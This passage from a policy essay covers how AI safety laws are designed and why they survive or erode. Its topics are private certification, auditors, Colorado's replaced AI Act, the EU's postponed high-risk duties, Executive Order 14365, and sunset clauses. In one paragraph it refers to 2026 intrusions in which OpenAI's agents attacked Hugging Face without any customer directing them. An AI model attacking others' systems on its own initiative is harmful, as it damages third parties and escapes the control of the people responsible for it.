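Ball proposes instead that private organisations do most of the regulating. The government would authorise several of them, and a developer could choose one to certify that it met a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect the developer from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when customers misused its models. A developer could also decline certification and face the ordinary risk of being sued.

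Ball argues that private bodies could adapt faster than a central regulator, and that competition would reveal which methods work. The private bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly. Ball wants the government to supervise these bodies, and his proposal includes safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

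California considered a similar scheme in SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, backed the bill, but it did not pass that year.

The main worry about such schemes is that companies choose who judges them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities and could switch to another agency, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Government supervision can limit this problem, but officials need enough expertise to tell a strict body from a lax one, and the shortage of expertise was one reason for turning to private bodies.

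The incentive to join may also be weak. If certification costs a developer $10 million a year and it expects to lose only $4 million a year in lawsuits over misuse, it will stay out. A developer that expects to lose $40 million will join, but unless certification prevents much of the misuse, most of its savings will come from victims losing the right to sue.

Another limit is that Ball's protection covers only misuse by customers. No customer told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in the 2026 intrusions, so a certified OpenAI would have faced the same nuisance claim from California. This counts in the proposal's favour, because it leaves developers responsible for what their systems do on their own, but it also means that the incentive to join is unrelated to that danger.

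Private bodies seem more useful for checking compliance with a binding duty than for replacing it. Illinois already uses them this way, though developers there choose their own auditors and the state does not license them. The FRONTIER Act's independent assessors would play a similar role for the largest developers. Legislators could go further and have a public agency assign auditors and pay them from a fee on all large developers. Auditors would then have less reason to please the companies they audit, and they could still hire specialists at salaries a state agency cannot offer.

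## How safety laws survive or are undone

A legislature that requires AI developers to hire auditors can later repeal the requirement, postpone it or leave the regulator without staff. By then, most voters have probably stopped paying attention, but the developers still employ lobbyists. In 2026, Colorado and the European Union both retreated from major AI rules that had not yet taken effect.

### The years after enactment

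Policy feedback is the effect a policy has, once in force, on who supports or opposes it. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, distinguish feedback that reinforces a policy from feedback that undermines it. They complain that analysts usually ask only whether a bill can pass.

New government programmes are fragile. The political scientist Eric Patashnik said on Grossmann's Niskanen Center podcast that in each of its first ten years, a programme has about a 1 per cent chance of ending and a 4 to 5 per cent chance of either ending or changing. At those rates, about one programme in ten would end within ten years, and more than a third would end or change. These figures come from research on spending programmes, whose recipients may fight to keep their money. A safety law with no obvious recipients could be more fragile.

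Official interest in AI safety has already faded once. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers covered biological threats and self-replicating models, but the group's 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Kraus attributes the change to the Trump administration, geopolitical competition, lobbying and growing evidence that AI was profitable.

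The intrusions of 2026 revived the interest, but a law passed because of a crisis can become easier to attack as the crisis recedes. Patashnik and Zelizer warned in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that if markets were booming ten years after the Dodd-Frank banking reforms, opponents could argue that the rules addressed a crisis long past. A few years without a major incident would give opponents of an AI law the same argument.

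### Tax reform and airline deregulation

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik studied reforms that help the general public at the expense of organised groups. His best-known contrast is between a tax reform that eroded and an airline reform that lasted.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed dozens of tax breaks and cut tax rates. The top rate of income tax fell from 50 to 28 per cent, according to *The Promise and Limits of Fundamental Tax Reform* (Mehrotra and Bayer, 2019). The economist Milton Friedman predicted that lobbyists would soon bring the loopholes back. Tax breaks fell from 8.7 per cent of GDP in 1986 to 6 per cent in 1988, but had climbed to 7.5 per cent by 2002. The top tax rate had risen to 39.6 per cent by 1993.

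Patashnik argues that the reform eroded because Congress changed the tax code without changing how it made tax law. The same committees could still hand out tax breaks, and no new procedure made this harder. Thorndike, who writes on tax history, also says the act did nothing to change tax politics. Mehrotra and Bayer also give other causes, including weak public support and large budget deficits. The deficits probably explain much of the rise in tax rates, which few lobbyists would have wanted. The erosion was only partial, since tax breaks were still a smaller share of the economy in 2002 than before the reform.

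When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also set a date for abolishing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected the existing carriers. Patashnik found that the airlines that had benefited most from regulation went bankrupt, new ones entered, and companies invested in route networks designed for an open market (summarised in Kelman, 2008, *How to sustain reforms*). Anyone who wanted the old system back would have had to fight these companies without an agency to help.

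Supporters of AI safety can copy only part of what happened with airline deregulation. Deregulation removed duties, so it needed no inspectors to keep working, while a safety law needs somebody to enforce it every year. Most supporters also don't want to bankrupt AI developers. But the contrast suggests that a law is more likely to last if businesses make plans that depend on it and its opponents can no longer go to the officials who used to help them.

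### How opponents reversed state energy laws

*Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), by the political scientist Leah Stokes, examines clean-energy laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio. Stokes interviewed 108 people involved in energy policy, according to Wuebben's (2020) review in *Energy Policy*. She calls the gap between what people expect from a law and what it does the "fog of enactment". In her survey of state politicians and their aides, only 20 per cent thought they could be very certain of a bill's effects, even in the field they knew best.

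A law's effects become clearer once it is in force. Fernandez and Rodrik expected experience to win over people who had wrongly feared a reform. Stokes shows that experience can also alert opponents who had underestimated a law's effects. Electric utilities and conservative groups saw what renewable energy standards did in the first states to adopt them, then organised across state lines to weaken the standards.

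Opponents of state clean energy laws often weakened them without a public fight over repeal. UC Santa Barbara's *Power Plays* describes how the fossil fuel industry made the wording of a 2005 Texas solar requirement more ambiguous and argued that the requirement wasn't binding. Solar power in Texas took another ten years to recover. In Arizona, the largest private utility spent $11 million on the 2014 election for the commission that regulates it. By 2017 the state had ended net metering, which pays owners of rooftop solar panels the retail price for their surplus power.

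Ohio legislators froze the state's renewable energy standard in 2014 even though polls favoured the standard and many companies opposed the freeze, according to Center for American Progress' *The Economic Fallout of the Freeze on Ohio’s Clean Energy Sector*. In 2019 House Bill 6 cut the standard from 12.5 to 8.5 per cent, according to E&E News' *Ohio rolls back RPS, boosts nuclear. Here’s why it matters*. O'Donnell, Pirik and Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Sweeping Energy Legislation* reports that the bill also ended the standard after 2026 and charged electricity customers $170 million a year, with $150 million to subsidise two nuclear plants and the rest for solar projects. A jury later convicted the speaker of the Ohio House over a bribery scheme behind the bill.

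Stokes chose states where clean energy had stalled or gone backwards, so her cases cannot show how often this happens. The Breakthrough Institute's *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"* also objects that her account is too simple. Some utilities support clean-energy standards, and net metering can shift costs from rich homeowners to poorer ones, so ending it wasn't clearly a loss for the public. But later events support her warning. Legal Planet's *Renewable Energy Policy After the Federal Retreat* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of states have made renewable projects harder to develop since Trump returned to office, despite the industry's large size and falling costs.

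Some decisions about AI law attract as little public attention as Culpepper found in takeover law. New York's new office can write reporting rules, California's officials will recommend changes to definitions, and European standards bodies decide what the AI Act's general terms mean in practice. Developers can afford to send experts to all three. Safety groups also need people to read the drafts, but donors may be less eager to fund that than a campaign.

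### How Colorado replaced its AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first comprehensive state law on AI. It dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophe, covering "high-risk" systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), the act mainly required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes, assess their systems' impact, and let people correct errors and appeal decisions.

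Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, then used a special session that August to postpone the start to 30 June 2026. Consumer advocates and businesses kept negotiating. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry said the law would drive companies away from the state.

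President Trump's executive order of December 2025 then singled out the Colorado act as burdensome. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the act, mainly on free-speech grounds. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to LawFuel. The department argued, among other things, that the act's rules on discrimination made companies treat people differently by race and sex.

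Three days later, a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* reports that xAI would delay its full request for an injunction until the state adopted detailed rules or a replacement law. Weiser agreed not to enforce the act in the meantime. No court decided whether the act was constitutional.

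Legislators passed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 12 May, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Polis signed it two days later. The new law takes effect in January 2027 and covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes duties to keep documentation and inform consumers, and some individual rights. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

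Legislators had already postponed the act four months before the White House issued its executive order. The lawsuit probably hastened a retreat that business opposition and the governor's doubts had begun. Polis even supported the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The act also never took effect, so nobody stood to lose a benefit they had already used, such as appealing a refused loan.

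Democrats controlled both chambers in Colorado, and most of them voted to replace the law. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more states in November 2026. That may help safety groups pass new laws there, but Colorado's vote suggests they can't rely on a friendly party to keep those laws.

### Europe's postponement

The EU AI Act also sets requirements for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and some countries had not set up their enforcement authorities.

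The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

Companies fairly complained that complying with a broad duty is expensive when nobody can say what satisfies it. But company staff do much of the work on European technical standards, and a delay in a little-known standards committee became a reason to delay the law. There is no good evidence that companies slowed the standards on purpose. The Commission also faced outside pressure. Kraus notes that Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause and that the Trump administration had lobbied against implementing the act. The Commission had already withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability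 in early 2025.

The same law that postponed these duties also banned, from December 2026, AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those harms have identifiable victims, while the harms a risk assessment prevents may never become visible. The law did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had begun a year earlier and matter most for catastrophic risk.

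### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after Congress had failed to preempt state AI laws. The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge those laws in court. It also threatened to withhold broadband money from states and directed officials to draft a preemption bill that would spare state laws on child safety. That exception could have split child-safety groups from the rest of the alliance that defeated the moratorium.

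An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress to act or a court to agree with it. Broadband Breakfast cites Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), who argues that the president has no authority to ban state AI regulation. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement arguing that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. By the end of November, no court appeared to have ruled against a state AI law as a result of the task force's work or the commission's theory.

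The order can still affect states, because a lawsuit costs a state money and gives hesitant legislators a reason to retreat, as in Colorado. California, New York and Illinois kept their frontier laws, which have narrower aims and fewer opponents. But one of the Justice Department's arguments against Colorado could also apply to those laws. The department claimed that Colorado's disclosure requirements forced companies to speak, and all three frontier laws make developers publish safety plans. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that a California law making social media companies report on how they moderated content probably violated the First Amendment. A state could defend a safety plan as factual information about a dangerous product, but some judges may disagree.

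### What could hold an AI law in place

Start dates may matter as much as anything in the text of these laws.

| Rule | Adopted | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | February 2026 | Replaced before it started |
| EU high-risk duties | 2024 | August 2026 for most | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | January 2026 | In force |
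| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | January 2027 | About to start |
| SB 315 (Illinois), plans and audits | 2026 | 2028 | Not started |

When a law has passed but not yet taken effect, the companies it will cover already fear it, but nobody benefits from it yet. America's Social Security programme had a similar problem. Workers began paying its tax in 1937 but were not due to receive regular pensions until 1942, so in 1939 Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940. Patashnik and Zelizer count this among the changes that rescued the programme. Opponents of the Illinois audit duty similarly have until 2028 to weaken it before any auditor depends on it. Legislators have to balance that risk against the time auditors need to prepare.

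Investments can also protect a law if companies would lose them on repeal. Suppose a developer spends $10 million setting up a testing and reporting system and $5 million a year running it. Blocking the law would save the developer $35 million over five years, but repealing it once the system exists would save only $25 million over the next five. The developer then has less reason to fight the law but still gains from repeal. By contrast, a return to the old rules could have ruined an airline that had built its routes around deregulation. Compliance systems alone are therefore weak protection. The law would be safer if other businesses depended on it, for example if insurers used audit reports to set prices or hospitals refused to buy from a developer without one.

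An agency with staff and money can keep enforcing a law after the public loses interest. New York's office has an advantage because developers fund it, although legislators could still cut its powers. A federal agency is more exposed to a hostile president, who can stop its work without repealing the law, as happened to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2025. Independence helps protect an agency. Patashnik found that strong administrative capacity doesn't by itself make a reform last, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's account of his book.

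Regular public information gives journalists and legislators something to check every year and can correct false claims about who pays. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, and charged the richest beneficiaries up to $800 a year extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Support collapsed even among poorer people who stood to gain, and Congress repealed the expansion after 16 months. An AI regulator could publish how many companies its law covers and what compliance costs them, which would make it harder for opponents to tell every start-up that it will be regulated next. California's yearly summary of incidents, due from 2027, will serve this purpose only if officials add such figures.

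### Would auditors defend safety or their fees?

People who benefit from safety rules are too scattered to defend them well. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that laws with scattered beneficiaries sometimes last because they create work for service providers, who then defend the laws to protect their "spoils". For AI, the likely defenders are the companies and nonprofits that audit and evaluate models.

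Illinois's audit requirement will guarantee customers for AI auditors if it survives until 2028. California's AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would give auditors a common legal status, and they might form a trade association around it. According to Olson's theory, they can organise easily because they are a handful of firms with the same source of income.

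Auditors would still be a small lobby. If ten developers each paid $2 million a year for audits, the audit industry would earn $20 million. At a 20 per cent profit margin, it would have no financial reason to spend more than $4 million a year defending the audit requirement. That is less than a tenth of what OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent on lobbying in 2025. Auditors' main political asset would be their knowledge. An auditor who can tell legislators how many faults her firm found last year is a better witness than an advocate predicting a disaster, provided her contracts let her speak.

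The history of accounting suggests that auditing requirements can last, but that auditors may resist the rules that make their work trustworthy. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission tried to stop accounting firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. Several of the largest firms lobbied against the plan, and the commission settled for a weaker rule. That year Arthur Andersen earned slightly more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Congress then required auditors to examine large listed companies' internal financial controls, and it kept that requirement when it exempted smaller companies in 2010.

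Service providers who profit from a bad rule can also keep it in place. In the 1990s, Congress tried to make government purchasing more flexible by limiting how losing bidders could challenge contracts. Kelman, who helped lead those reforms, relays Patashnik's regret that the reforms did not put the lawyers who handled these challenges out of business. The lawyers remained a group with an interest in the old system.

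AI auditors would probably defend a yearly audit requirement whether or not the audits worked. They would have less reason to support a cheaper test that found more faults, or a stricter standard that might drive away clients. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR care more directly about safety, but they rely on developers for access to models. It would help if a public agency assigned the auditors. Legislators could also require auditors to publish their findings, and could remove those that miss serious faults. Auditing firms would then have a commercial reason to defend strict audits, since they would need to be strict to stay in business.

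### When a lasting rule is a bad rule

It is only good for a law to last if the law itself is good, and early AI laws may well be based on mistaken ideas about what makes models dangerous. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, shows how a long-lasting law can cause problems. It requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Opponents of a project can sue if they think the study is inadequate, so agencies write longer studies to protect themselves. By the 2010s, a full review took about four and a half years on average, and the final document was often more than 600 pages long.

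The act now also delays wind farms, solar plants and the power lines they need. In 2005 Congress let some oil and gas wells skip a full review, but not wind and solar projects. A law that environmentalists won to protect nature can therefore make it harder to replace fossil fuels. The act survived for decades with few changes, partly because local opponents of almost any project could use it. Congress set deadlines and page limits for reviews in 2023, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on the scope of a review.

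AI regulation could have a similar problem. If a rule required a long risk report before every model release, competitors or unrelated campaigners could use it to delay products, including safety improvements. Companies might also write reports that protect them in court but contain little information about the model. The three state frontier laws mostly avoid this problem because they don't require official approval before a release and leave enforcement mainly to the attorney general.

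Environmental review is also a selective example. The Clean Air Act has lasted about as long and has greatly reduced pollution, and Congress and regulators have tightened its standards over time. The delays caused by environmental review are also much easier to count than its benefits, because some of the worst projects it prevented left no trace.

The best way to keep a safety law effective as AI changes is to make some parts of it harder to amend than others. The duty to report incidents, the regulator's funding and whistleblower protections will probably remain useful however AI develops. Computing thresholds and testing methods are likely to become outdated, so officials should be able to revise them without reopening the whole law.

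### Sunsets and reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. This appeals to people who worry about outdated rules and can win over a doubtful legislator. But it means the law's supporters must win another vote to keep it. Under the US Senate's 60-vote rule, blocking the renewal of an expiring law takes fewer senators than repealing a permanent one.

Patashnik told Grossmann that programmes likely to win strong supporters quickly, such as dental care for pensioners, should have short terms, because those supporters will force a renewal. He said programmes with scattered beneficiaries should be as permanent as possible and last at least ten years. AI safety duties clearly belong in the second group. A three-year sunset would expire before most people had noticed any benefit, and perhaps during another lull in public interest.

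A review clause is safer because it requires officials to report on how a law is working but leaves the law in force unless legislators act. Opponents can still misuse it. *Coming Clean in Ohio*, an account by the campaign group Earthjustice, describes how the governor's office defended the 2014 freeze as a chance to check that the renewable standard was working. Polis similarly asked Colorado's legislators to reconsider the AI Act before anyone had seen it work. A review should therefore start only after the law's duties have been in force for two or three years, and those duties should stay in force during the review. The law should also specify what the reviewers must examine, such as compliance costs, faults that auditors found and incidents that companies failed to report.

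A sunset clause makes more sense for the concessions developers receive than for the safety duties they accept. If Congress blocks state laws on frontier AI for five years, states regain their powers afterward unless Congress extends the block. Developers would need a new law to keep that protection, while the safety duties would stay in force without one.
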